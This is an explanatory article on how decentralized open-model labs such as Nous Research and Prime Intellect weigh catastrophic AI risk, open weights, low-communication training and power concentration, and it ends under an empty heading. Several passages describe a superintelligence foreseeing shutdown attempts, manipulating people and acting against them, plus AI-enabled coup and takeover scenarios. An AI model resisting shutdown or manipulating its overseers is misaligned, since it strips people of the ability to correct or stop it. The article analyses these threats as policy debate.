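# How decentralized open-model labs treat catastrophic AI risk and regulation

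## The labs, the people who speak for them, and the terms of the dispute

Decentralized open-model labs are companies that publish AI models for anyone to download and have developed ways to train them on computers in many places with different owners. Nous Research and Prime Intellect are the most prominent. Both contrast themselves with closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them.

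The leaders of the decentralized labs disagree with much of the AI safety field about which danger is worst. Many safety researchers worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. This could happen through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests in ways people can no longer stop, or through misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI for something like a biological or cyber attack. The labs' leaders mostly worry more about power concentration, in which a few companies, governments or people hold decisive power because they control advanced AI. Someone who fears loss of control or misuse has reason to want a small number of developers whom a government can watch and, if necessary, stop, but someone who fears power concentration sees that arrangement as the danger.

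### The companies and their founders

Nous Research began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter, according to *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, for which Schwartz (2025) interviewed co-founder Karan Malhotra. The volunteers made a series of models called Hermes by further training models that larger companies had released, chiefly Meta's Llama and those of the French firm Mistral. They wanted a model that follows its user's views instead of its maker's. When it introduced Hermes 3, Nous Research complained that many closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". The group became a company in 2023. A June 2025 copy of its Wikipedia article, kept by PrivacyTools, lists four founders: Jeffrey Quesnelle, then chief executive; Malhotra, head of behavior; Shivani Mitra; and the pseudonymous developer Teknium,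 head of post-training. The programmer Simon Willison credits Teknium with building the related OpenHermes models and publishing the data behind them, more than a million examples. By October 2026 the chief executive was Dillon Rolnick, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*.

Prime Intellect became publicly known in April 2024, when its founders, Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, announced a platform for pooling spare computing power from around the world. The company told Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, that contributors of computers, money and code would share ownership of the resulting models. Weisser, the chief executive, earlier co-founded VitaDAO, a collective that funds scientific research, according to the investor Radical Ventures. Hagemann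 co-wrote the technical reports on the company's first two main models, INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. INTELLECT-1, released in November 2024, has 10 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025 with 32 billion, and INTELLECT-3 in November 2025 with 106 billion.

A smaller company, Pluralis Research, shares the suspicion of concentrated power but proposes a different remedy. Its founder, Alexander Long, wants many contributors to train a model together without any of them being able to extract all of it. The model would stay inside the network, and the contributors would share what it earns. USV, a venture capital firm that invested in Pluralis, calls this "Actually Open AI", although nobody could download the finished model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites Long's writing on the risks of such a network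 as a sign that people building decentralized AI recognize the "no off-switch" problem, and adds that they have no clear solution to it.

Like Nous, EleutherAI started among volunteers on Discord. It began in 2020, released large language models for anyone to download before Nous existed, and became a nonprofit research institute in 2023. Its history shows that a lab can be committed to open models without having investors or a product to sell.

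### Open weights

A language model consists of its parameters, also called weights, and a comparatively small program that runs them. A developer releases a model with open weights by posting the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or make anyone install a safer version.

The labs usually call releasing a model's weights "open source", though the phrase can cover much more. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect also published the training data, the training software and intermediate versions of the model, so that outsiders could study how it was made. Weights alone do not allow that, but they are enough for someone to run the model privately or retrain it for a new purpose, which is why most of the safety dispute is about releasing weights.

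Most of the labs' better-known models are post-trained versions of models that others built. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, uses far more data than most later work. Post-training then shapes the result into an assistant, a coder or a reasoner. Hermes started from Llama, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In 2026 Nous post-trained a model from Alibaba to "reinforce Western values". The labs therefore depend heavily on larger companies being willing to release weights. Kryś and colleagues observe that decentralized training would matter more if those companies stopped.

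### Distributed and decentralized training

The labs are also defined by how they train their models. Engineers long used "distributed training" for any run that split work among several chips, which now describes every large model. Kryś and colleagues propose a more useful distinction. They call training distributed when one organization coordinates computers at several distant sites, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They call it decentralized when independent contributors supply the computers and no central party coordinates them. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, instead treats both Meta's Llama 3 and INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, calling the first "organizational" and the second "community-driven". The difference between the two matters greatly for governance, because a regulator who wants to inspect or halt Meta's run can go to Meta.

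Slow connections between sites are an obstacle for both kinds of training. In data parallelism, the ordinary method, many copies of a model train at once on different data and exchange updates after every step. The cables inside a data center can carry that traffic. The connections between the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed inside a data center.

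Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to talk far less often. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the method came from Google DeepMind, a closed lab. It works in rounds:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps, typically 500.
3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved from the common starting point, and the sites average those changes.
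4. A second optimization procedure applies the average to the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. The sites receive the new version and begin again.

At the end of each round, the k sites compute the average difference Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the shared model at the start of the round and θᵢ is site i's copy at the end. The procedure then uses Δ like an ordinary gradient, to determine the direction in which to adjust the model. The sites need to communicate only when they compute Δ, so training alone for 500 steps per round requires 500 times fewer exchanges than communicating after every step.

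Copies that train alone for hundreds of steps could drift too far apart for their average to be any good. Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight sites. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for an ordinary run that used the same computation and communicated at every step. A run that made eight times as many updates one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Letting the copies train alone for 1,000 steps instead of 50 worsened perplexity by only 2.9 percent. These models were tiny even by 2023 standards, and the result left open whether the method would work at a useful size or on an unreliable network.

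*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect pre-trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using computers from 30 independent providers on three continents. Each site trained alone for about 38 minutes, and merging the results then took one to seven minutes. The team also rounded each site's changes to the model to 8-bit numbers before sending them, and reports cutting traffic 400-fold overall. Nous used a related method, DisTrO, which compresses what the computers send one another, and built a network around it called Psyche, which coordinates the work on the Solana blockchain. Malhotra told Schwartz that crypto payments would give people a reason to lend idle computers and would discourage sabotage.

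These runs showed that training over the internet is feasible, but they did not produce leading models. Kryś and colleagues note that the early models scored below others of similar size and that the labs had aimed mainly to prove the concept. Hobbyists at home did not supply most of the computing. INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 112 H100s, which are expensive data-center chips, and Nous planned to open its network first to people with access to data centers.

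Prime Intellect's training runs were decentralized to different degrees. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, but their machines were connected to a master server that dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds. INTELLECT-2 was more decentralized in who could contribute, but less so in how the model was updated. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2* that outside volunteers, some of whom could use consumer hardware, generated the attempts. Trusted central machines then updated the model and sent out new versions through relay servers. Whoever controlled those central machines could have ended the run. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips for two months, with no outside contributors to the training computation.

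When Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, no training protocol yet met the strict definition of full decentralization, though Prime Intellect had named that as a goal. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter *Import AI 409* that success with INTELLECT-2 would change the number of groups that could hope to build AI of human-level generality. Kryś and colleagues were more reserved, because the biggest companies can adopt any low-communication method that proves useful and will still own the most chips.

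### What the companies do now

By late 2026 neither company's main product was a decentralized training network. Nous is best known for Hermes Agent, a program released in February 2026 that carries out tasks on a user's computer, remembers earlier projects and lets the user choose which company's model it uses. The program is open source, but the model the user chooses may be closed. Dina reports that Rolnick's plans center on a version for businesses.

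Prime Intellect sells computing power and the tools to customize and run models. Its own list of posts suggests that its focus changed around July 2025. Most entries until then concern collaborative training or the software for it, while later ones include a hub for training environments, hosted evaluations and a platform called Lab. The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, from October 2026, uses the trade's word for a young company that rents out AI computing. The company already had a commercial side in 2024. In the launch interview that year, Weisser described a marketplace for chips, "like finding a flight or hotel", and an October update to investors asked for introductions to AI teams looking for cheap computing.

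"Decentralized" therefore describes where these companies came from and what they say they want better than it describes what they sell. Their stated aims have also changed. In 2024 Prime Intellect spoke of collective ownership of AI models. In its INTELLECT-3 announcement, it describes a future in which "every company can be an AI company". Both aims oppose a few giants owning everything, but many companies having private models is quite different from the public owning a model in common. On an older home page, Nous Research promised to support the "unrestricted availability and use" of open-source language models. On the late 2026 version, it says it wants powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few", which keeps the political point but drops the word "unrestricted".

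### How to tell what they believe

A mission page like that is the most official evidence of a company's views because it commits the organization, but it is among the least informative because it is written to attract customers and recruits. The INTELLECT-3 announcement ends by endorsing "open superintelligence", meaning openly available AI far beyond human ability, and does not discuss catastrophic risk. That omission does not show whether the founders dismiss the risk, think openness reduces it, or thought a product launch was the wrong place to discuss it.

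Essays and long interviews are better sources for the labs' reasons. Nous's blog essay *From Black Box to Glass House* argues for transparent development. In Habibian's *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, a podcast of nearly two hours or more, Quesnelle had time to explain premises that a slogan leaves out. But an interview records only what one person said on one day. Quesnelle was still chief executive in mid-2025 and Rolnick held the post by October 2026, so Quesnelle's remarks from the earlier period were made as chief executive but do not commit the company now.

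Rowe's article contains both a founder's remark and a company statement. Weisser's comment that many people "ideologically want to create open AI models" is a founder's reading of the market. The company itself promised that anyone would be able to share in the models' ownership, and outsiders can fairly hold it to that. Investors' views are a further step removed from a lab's own position. USV's post on Pluralis says that the least safe number of superintelligent systems is one and that the odds improve as the number rises. Long may agree, but the post is quoting a USV colleague.

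A signature on an open letter is firm evidence of a public position, though the signer may not share every reason in the letter. Social media posts are weaker evidence because they are written quickly and often half joking. They are most useful when they match something the same person has argued at length.

Technical reports have a different use because they record what a lab did. The INTELLECT-2 report describes careful checks on whether strangers contributing to the training run used the right model, picked easy problems or cut their answers short. These checks protect the run from cheating. They do not test whether the finished model could help someone do serious harm, so a lab that does them well may not have tested for that at all.

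## What the leaders say about extinction and loss of control

Someone who opposes a pause in AI development could hold any of four views about extinction. They could think that AI will never be able to cause it, or that AI might but probably won't. They could take the danger seriously but think that AI's benefits, or the dangers of restricting it, are greater. Or they could take it seriously but think that a pause would not help, because somebody would build the technology anyway. These views are easy to confuse because they all lead to opposing a pause, but different evidence counts against each. Learning that AI systems resist being shut down should trouble someone who thinks extinction improbable. It would not change the mind of someone who already expects this and believes that nobody can stop development. That person would need evidence that governments could enforce a pause.

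Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research both discussed extinction and loss of control at length in early 2025. Neither claimed that extinction is impossible or gave a probability for it. Weisser considered it improbable and less important than other dangers. Quesnelle took it more seriously but did not believe that anyone could stop AI.

### Prime Intellect

Nathan Labenz interviewed Weisser and his co-founder Johannes Hagemann in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He asked how their expectations compared with those of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were predicting superhuman AI within a few years. Weisser gave the closed labs' forecasts a high probability and said that superintelligence would probably arrive within the next decade.

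He expected coding and mathematics to progress faster than medicine, because a computer cannot simulate everything that happens in a body. He also thought that people would use superintelligence only where it was extremely reliable. A car that drives itself correctly 95 percent of the time is useless, and nobody wants an investment agent that has a 1 percent chance of losing all their money. Demand for reliability gives some protection against mistakes that customers can see, but less against a system that works reliably while pursuing something its owners do not want. That failure is the main concern of alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend.

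Weisser imagined humanity directing a "gigantic workforce" of AIs, much as a good founder hires people more capable than himself in their specialties. He also compared this to the way democracy and markets already steer large companies and states, which he regards as a kind of superintelligence. He said humanity would "hopefully" stay on top. Labenz responded to the word "hopefully" by asking for his p(doom), the probability he assigns to an AI catastrophe.

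Weisser declined to give a p(doom) because he had met too many people who copied their number from someone else and could not explain it. He said that something will presumably destroy everything at some point over billions of years, but that when and how are so hard to know that the question is almost not worth pondering. He also disliked how people use the numbers, giving the example of someone with even a low p(doom) who demands heavy regulation in Europe, after which AI development leaves Europe.

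But in the same answer he said that good outcomes are more likely over shorter periods, and soon afterward that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. These are also judgments of probability, although he gave no figures. If the future is too uncertain for anyone to defend an estimate of 20 percent, it is also too uncertain for anyone to be confident that the risk is small. Labenz expressed the same uncertainty as a range, sometimes 5 to 95 percent and sometimes 10 to 90, which is too wide to settle a policy but makes the uncertainty clear. He meant that nobody had given him a good enough reason either to stop worrying or to give up.

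When Labenz asked whether worry about AI getting out of control was misplaced, Weisser compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which brought chaos but was still worth having. People cannot recover from extinction as they can from that kind of upheaval, so the comparison helps only if one already thinks AI's worst outcomes will be survivable. Weisser then said that a world government set up to prevent extinction would probably be a bigger risk than the "sci-fi scenarios" it was meant to prevent. His position therefore combines two of the four views, that extinction is improbable and that other dangers outweigh it.

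He does fear one kind of loss of control, in which people give it away. He worried about people "putting life on autopilot" and surrendering their freedoms to the state. But a few minutes earlier, he had said that a philanthropist fighting malaria should be happy to hand the work to an AI agent that could do it better. He did not explain how a society could delegate everything AI does better without ending up on autopilot.

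Weisser also treated alignment as a real problem. He wanted more funding for "superalignment", research on keeping AI that is much smarter than people aligned with them, and he called the closed labs' safety testing reasonable. He thought the only realistic way to solve the problem was to have AI systems do much of the science, with guardrails and human oversight. Some safety researchers hope for the same thing, but people would have to trust the systems' research before anyone had established how to make such systems trustworthy.

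Hagemann said much less. He agreed with Weisser and called a world with only one superintelligence the most dangerous outcome, but he did not join the exchange about doom or say how likely he thinks extinction is. Weisser made a similar point in 2026. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Vincent Weisser*, he argues that access to weights means little if a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving models. The profile does not mention extinction.

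### Nous Research

Nous Research took a more dismissive tone in *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay it published in 2024, before the US presidential election. "We risk the continuation of real horrors while trying to avoid those imagined," the company wrote, and warned that regulation based on fear might prevent a cure for cancer. It also accused some AI safety advocates of deliberately confusing "hypothetical catastrophic risks" with the question of whether a chatbot may say controversial things.

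Nous has a point about the confusion. A rule against offensive answers does nothing to keep an AI system under human control, and a company could use talk of catastrophe to justify ordinary censorship. But that is a complaint about how some people argue and gives no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. The contrast between real and imagined horrors is weaker. Cancer is real, but in 2024 an AI-designed cure for it was as hypothetical as an AI catastrophe, and both predictions depend on AI becoming much more capable. The essay's wording best fits the view that the danger is outweighed, though it also strongly suggests that the danger is improbable. In one passage Nous even mentions "unaligned AI", alongside criminals, as something that would ignore the rules.

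The company also wrote that tools are neutral, since a person can use a hammer to build a house or to kill. This argument is about misuse and has little to do with loss of control, because a hammer does not act on its own, as Quesnelle expected AI systems to do. In March 2025, he told Habibian that within two to three years there would very likely be models "with full agency" that could run experiments, interact with the real world and surpass the best humans at reasoning about code and other subjects.

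Quesnelle then argued that people could not simply unplug a superintelligence, because a system smarter than every human at everything would foresee the attempt, manipulate the people involved and act against them first. He was also skeptical that anyone could design a model that would not want to take over. He compared that effort to making a wish to a genie, where a slight mistake in the wording leads to disaster. His example was the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. Many safety researchers make both arguments to explain why they are afraid.

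He was nevertheless undecided about the long term. He said he would be more worried if he had a purely materialist view of the world, but as a devout Catholic he believed everything would ultimately be all right. He offered this as a personal conviction, and people who do not share his faith cannot use it to estimate the risk. Even those who do share it can believe that all will be well in the end without predicting that civilization will survive the next century.

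He justified continuing to build AI by arguing that nobody can stop it. He said AI is matrix multiplication, a kind of arithmetic that anyone can do, while an atomic bomb needs rare materials that governments can control. He therefore saw only two choices, letting a few people lock the technology down or giving everyone access to it. He called wide access Nous's "safety line". His words most clearly support the view that the danger is real but a pause could not prevent it.

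The argument about arithmetic has a gap, because although anyone can multiply matrices, few can do it on the scale that a leading model requires. Earlier in the same interview, Quesnelle had said that open developers could easily get data for training their own large models but lacked chips and a way to coordinate them. Habibian, who agreed with Quesnelle's conclusion, allowed that chips and computing clusters might be a physical point of control. A temporary pause could also be useful. If alignment is a research problem that takes time, a delay of a few years could help even if development then resumed.

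Quesnelle's plans are also hard to reconcile with his fears. He wanted decentralized AI to exist "nowhere" so that no one could shut it down or take it away. He meant this as protection against governments and companies, but it would also stop people from shutting down an AI that had become dangerous, the "no off-switch" problem Kryś and colleagues describe. He may think an off switch has little value because a true superintelligence would get around it, but it would matter more for a less capable system that people could still stop.

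For the near term, he proposed treating AI like a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites someone. Liability would give people who deploy AI a strong reason to be careful. But liability depends on courts being able to act after the harm, so it suits fraud or property damage better than a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

### The warnings of 2026

These interviews took place about eighteen months before the public argument over extinction in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. That criticism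 is fair, but it does not make the warning false. Quesnelle also described a danger for which he had no long-term remedy.

In his 2025 interview, Quesnelle complained that Anthropic's chief executive always called AI dangerous and then concluded that Anthropic should build it. He said he would take such warnings more seriously from someone who proposed outlawing AI and giving up their own shares. No leader of a closed lab has gone that far, but Anthropic's chief executive has since signed a statement that, according to Clark, asks the US government to support work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

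People who lead work on these risks give much higher estimates than Weisser's answers suggest. In February 2026, before a summit on threats to humanity's survival, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34 percent, the median was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Most of the people invited already thought the danger was worth devoting their careers to, and the figures include only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic also said that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle within the field. A poll of AI researchers in general could therefore give very different results.

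The question also combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Weisser fears that people will permanently lose their autonomy to machines, which some respondents would have counted as the catastrophe in question, so his dismissal of doom and their 25 percent partly concern different outcomes. The group also shared the labs' concern about concentrated power to a surprising degree. Of the 59 respondents, 43 said the field should direct more effort to the risk of people using AI to take over, while on average the group leaned slightly toward less effort on takeover by misaligned AI.

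People who support open models can still have a high p(doom). Emad Mostaque co-founded Stability AI, which released the popular open image generator Stable Diffusion. Introducing him on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Shapira said that Mostaque had put his p(doom) at 50 percent and had signed several statements on extinction risk.

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, whose Llama models Nous started from, disagrees more directly with Quesnelle's view that people cannot choose to stop. In November 2026, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he also called the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable "lazy thinking". Both men expect systems that people may be unable to control, but Wang thinks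 people can still choose a different path.

### Whether open weights help with alignment

Both labs also argue that openness makes AI easier to keep safe. Nous Research wrote that closed weights stifle safety research because outsiders cannot freely test a model's defenses, which leaves progress to two or three corporations. With open source, it argued, people do not have to trust the developer because they can "inspect and verify". Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not want to hand health care or education to a black box. He said that outsiders who find ways to make an open model ignore its restrictions can also develop fixes, and that the world would be much safer if every leading model were open.

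This is partly right, because a researcher who has a model's weights can observe what happens inside it and change parts of it to see what effect that has. A customer of a closed lab sees little more than the answers. Labenz, who had tested closed models for safety, said that he had only been able to send them requests and had received very little information, though such access had since improved a bit. He had also invested in Goodfire, a company that was able to study the inner workings of Llama 3 because Meta had published the weights. A closed lab can also let outside researchers study its models this way, but it chooses who they are and can end the arrangement.

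Labenz did not accept that inspecting a model amounts to verifying it. He replied that models with published weights are "not that much less of a black box" and that nobody was close to being able to examine Llama and conclude that it was fully under control. Programmers can read the instructions in ordinary source code, but nobody wrote a model's weights to express a particular rule. This undermines Nous's comparison with the open operating system Linux, whose community, it wrote, finds and fixes security flaws more than 50 percent faster than private companies do. A Linux programmer can find the faulty line, fix it and send out an update, while someone who discovers worrying behavior in a language model may not know which weights cause it.

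The labs' own leaders have also said that the inner workings of models are hard to understand. Quesnelle told Habibian that "we don't really know" what a language model's internal parts represent, including the patterns that Nous's own compression method selects and sends between computers during training. Hagemann and Labenz discussed mixtures of experts, a common design for large models in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Labenz hoped that the subnetworks could specialize by subject, so that a developer could remove the one that knew virology before releasing the model. Hagemann replied that models left to learn for themselves do not divide the work by subject, but in a way that is harder for people to interpret. He thought that a developer could force them to divide it by subject, but would probably get a worse model.

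Weisser saw more hope in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the time, users of the open model R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could read all of its reasoning, while OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its comparable models. Weisser acknowledged that such a model may switch to Chinese or produce fragments that nobody understands, and that its reasoning may not work like a human's. A closed lab could also show the reasoning without releasing the weights, so Weisser's point supports making reasoning visible more than it supports open models.

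Labenz also used R1 as his main example of why releasing weights is risky. DeepSeek had made existing midsize open models much better at reasoning, probably better than their original developers would have predicted. So even if outsiders inspected a model thoroughly and found nothing alarming before releasing it, someone could later make it dangerous with a new training method, and no one could then withdraw it. Labenz thought society had been safe so far mostly because the available models were not very powerful.

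He wanted researchers to have deep access to models while someone kept the ability to take the models back. Weisser suggested similar access, saying that closed labs should let a group of outsiders look into their systems and run tests that ordinary customers cannot. Outsiders could then study the leading models without anyone publishing the weights, so the need for inspection is a good reason to give many more researchers access to closed models. It is a reason to release the weights to everyone only if one does not trust companies or governments to choose the inspectors. Nous and Weisser do not, because they fear what a few powerful institutions would do with control of advanced AI.

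## The argument that spreading AI widely is safer than concentrating it

Nous Research and the founders of Prime Intellect think that a catastrophe becomes less likely when many people control powerful AI. They made the case in pieces, in an essay, a company announcement and a long interview. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever controls it. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that his greatest worry was a few states and technology giants holding all of the superintelligence, which would leave much of humanity without a say.
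2. Anyone who holds that power alone can abuse it, even if the AI obeys perfectly. Nous Research suggested that people should perhaps worry less about AI than about whoever controls it, and asked which politician a reader would trust with exclusive control.
3. Many holders check one another. Weisser said that people cannot defend themselves against an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work) unless they have one too.
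4. Open weights and decentralized training create many holders. Nous wrote that groups can now pool their computing power, and Prime Intellect (2024) presented its planned network as a way to open the power to shape AI to anyone able to contribute.
5. Spreading AI therefore reduces catastrophic risk. Hagemann, who most feared a single superintelligence, wanted AI widely distributed, and Nous called open-source AI and distributed training a "prudent counterbalance" to the abuse of power.

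Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth does not necessarily follow. Releasing a model increases both the number of people who could stop an abuser and the number of potential abusers. Spreading AI reduces the risk only if the added restraint outweighs the added danger.

### What a sole holder could do

Before the 2024 US election, Nous asked left-leaning readers how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling powerful AI, and right-leaning readers how they would feel about Kamala Harris determining what counts as misinformation. It added that a voter who trusts the current leader is safe for two terms at most.

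Nous's question about trusting politicians with the "exclusive keys to superintelligence" is a good argument against exclusive control, because almost everyone can think of a politician they would not trust with them. But Nous also used it against licensing, which would give a president much less power than owning the only superintelligence would. Courts can overrule a licensing agency, and a legislature can abolish it. Open release also raises a question of trust, because any stranger would be able to download the model.

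*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper, argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself. Someone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains in detail how concentrated control of AI could help a few people seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey only the head of state. A company's chief executive could secretly order its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive. That generation could do the same to its successors until some of them ended up running military equipment.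 Or a few executives could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Plotters might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

None of this requires the AI to malfunction. A system perfectly aligned with one person would follow that person's orders even in a coup, so success in alignment research could make a coup easier. Nous was therefore right to treat the people in control as a separate problem. However, Davidson and colleagues reason from scenarios and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In April 2025, they also thought these coups would require AI much more capable than anything then available.

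Other researchers describe ways for a company to gain this kind of power without a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers a government that comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which could give the company power it never sought. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever has superintelligence first could use force to stop every other AI program. Open developers would be stopped too, so their existence today does not guarantee that they could restrain whoever has superintelligence later.

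### Whether many holders would restrain one another

Davidson and colleagues agree with the labs that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Labenz was also sympathetic, comparing AI to a drug that is harmless in the leaf but dangerous once purified. But he struggled to imagine a stable equilibrium in a world where everyone has powerful AI, and he asked Weisser to describe one. Weisser talked about daily life, saying that people with enough money would still choose to work and prefer restaurants and theaters staffed by humans. He did not explain what would keep the balance of power stable.

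The balance of power between developers could tip quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In that case, a developer four months behind would have little hope of restraining the leader, and thousands of people with last year's open model would have even less.

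Rivals might also fight instead of restraining one another. A supporter of decentralization predicts in a CryptoSlate opinion piece that AGIs built by activists, nationalists and corporations will come into conflict, first in code, then in trade and finally in physical space. The piece gives no evidence for that sequence, but the worry is reasonable. Developers with close competitors have less time for safety work. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single central project could ease the race, invest more in safety and protect its weights better from theft. They still recommend avoiding one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because it would make a coup easier.

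Governments can deter each other because they can usually identify an attacker and retaliate, but they cannot deter someone who stays anonymous or does not mind dying. Society therefore needs defenses that block the attack itself. Weisser's remark about needing an AGI of one's own makes most sense for software, where a defender's AI can find and fix a flaw before an attacker's AI exploits it. A powerful model at home would not protect anyone from a new virus unless someone also made and distributed a vaccine.

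Weisser knew this, and said that vaccines, early detection and other defenses could keep the next pandemic from becoming a serious problem. Prime Intellect had helped train METAGENE-1, a model for detecting pathogens in wastewater. But people can copy a new model around the world in a day, while vaccine factories and monitoring networks take much longer to build, so his argument is much stronger if the defenses are in place before the model is released.

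Davidson and colleagues treat each capability separately. They would share help with strategy widely, because it is mostly useful and is dangerous mainly when only one person has it. They would give hacking abilities first to people who protect critical computer systems. Employees and outside auditors would share the ability to do AI research, and several government bodies would oversee weapons design. A closed developer can try to enforce these distinctions by giving different users different access, but releasing the weights of a general model gives everyone whatever abilities it has.

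### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for wide release depends on defense. Suppose three companies hold powerful AI, and each has a 5 percent chance of abusing it and causing a catastrophe. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Now suppose ten thousand holders have the AI instead. Each is far more trustworthy than the companies, with only a 0.01 percent chance of attempting a catastrophic attack. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. More generally, if n holders each have a probability p of attempting an attack, and defenses stop a share d of attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

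| Holders | Chance that each makes an attempt | Attempts that defenses stop | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | None | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 85% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 85% | 78% |

In this example, wide release is as safe as limiting AI to the three companies only if defenses stop about 85 percent of attempts at misuse. With ten times as many holders, defenses would have to stop more than 98 percent. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that only a very tiny minority of people would misuse AGI. Only one in 10,000 holders tries to in this example, but without defenses the risk is still much higher than with three companies.

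Different numbers could reverse the result. If each holder's chance were 0.001 percent, the overall risk would be under 10 percent even with no defenses. Nobody knows the true figure, and once the weights are public, nobody can limit them to a small or trustworthy group. Society has more control over its defenses, so the argument for wide release depends heavily on how well they work.

The calculation also understates the risk of wide release because it replaces the three companies with ten thousand other holders, when release would actually add those holders while the companies kept their own systems. If the companies remained as dangerous as before, the combined risk would be 68 percent without defenses and 26 percent with defenses that stopped 85 percent of the new holders' attempts. Release would reduce the total only if it also made the companies less dangerous. With the 85 percent defenses,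 each company's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. If defenses stopped 99 percent of attempts, a fall to 4.7 percent would be enough.

Treating holders as independent is another simplification that could change the answer in either direction. A war or an extremist movement could lead many of them to attack at the same time. For a given chance of attack per holder, such clustering makes it less likely that anyone attacks, but defenses that can handle one attack might fail against a hundred at once.

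The harms may also be very unequal. Davidson and colleagues think AI could keep the leaders of a coup in power indefinitely, which could be far worse than an attack from which people recover. The three companies would cause 0.15 catastrophes on average, and the ten thousand holders would cause one. If each catastrophe caused by the companies were more than about seven times as harmful as one caused by the holders, wide release would do less harm on average even without defenses. This argument does not hold if one of the ten thousand can cause human extinction.

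Finally, the example leaves out how holders restrain one another, which is central to the labs' case. Each holder's 0.01 percent should be lower if rivals deter abuse, and higher if they frighten one another into racing or striking first. The three companies would also watch one another, so comparing them with a single dictator would make concentration look worse than it is.

### Whether open weights weaken the biggest holders

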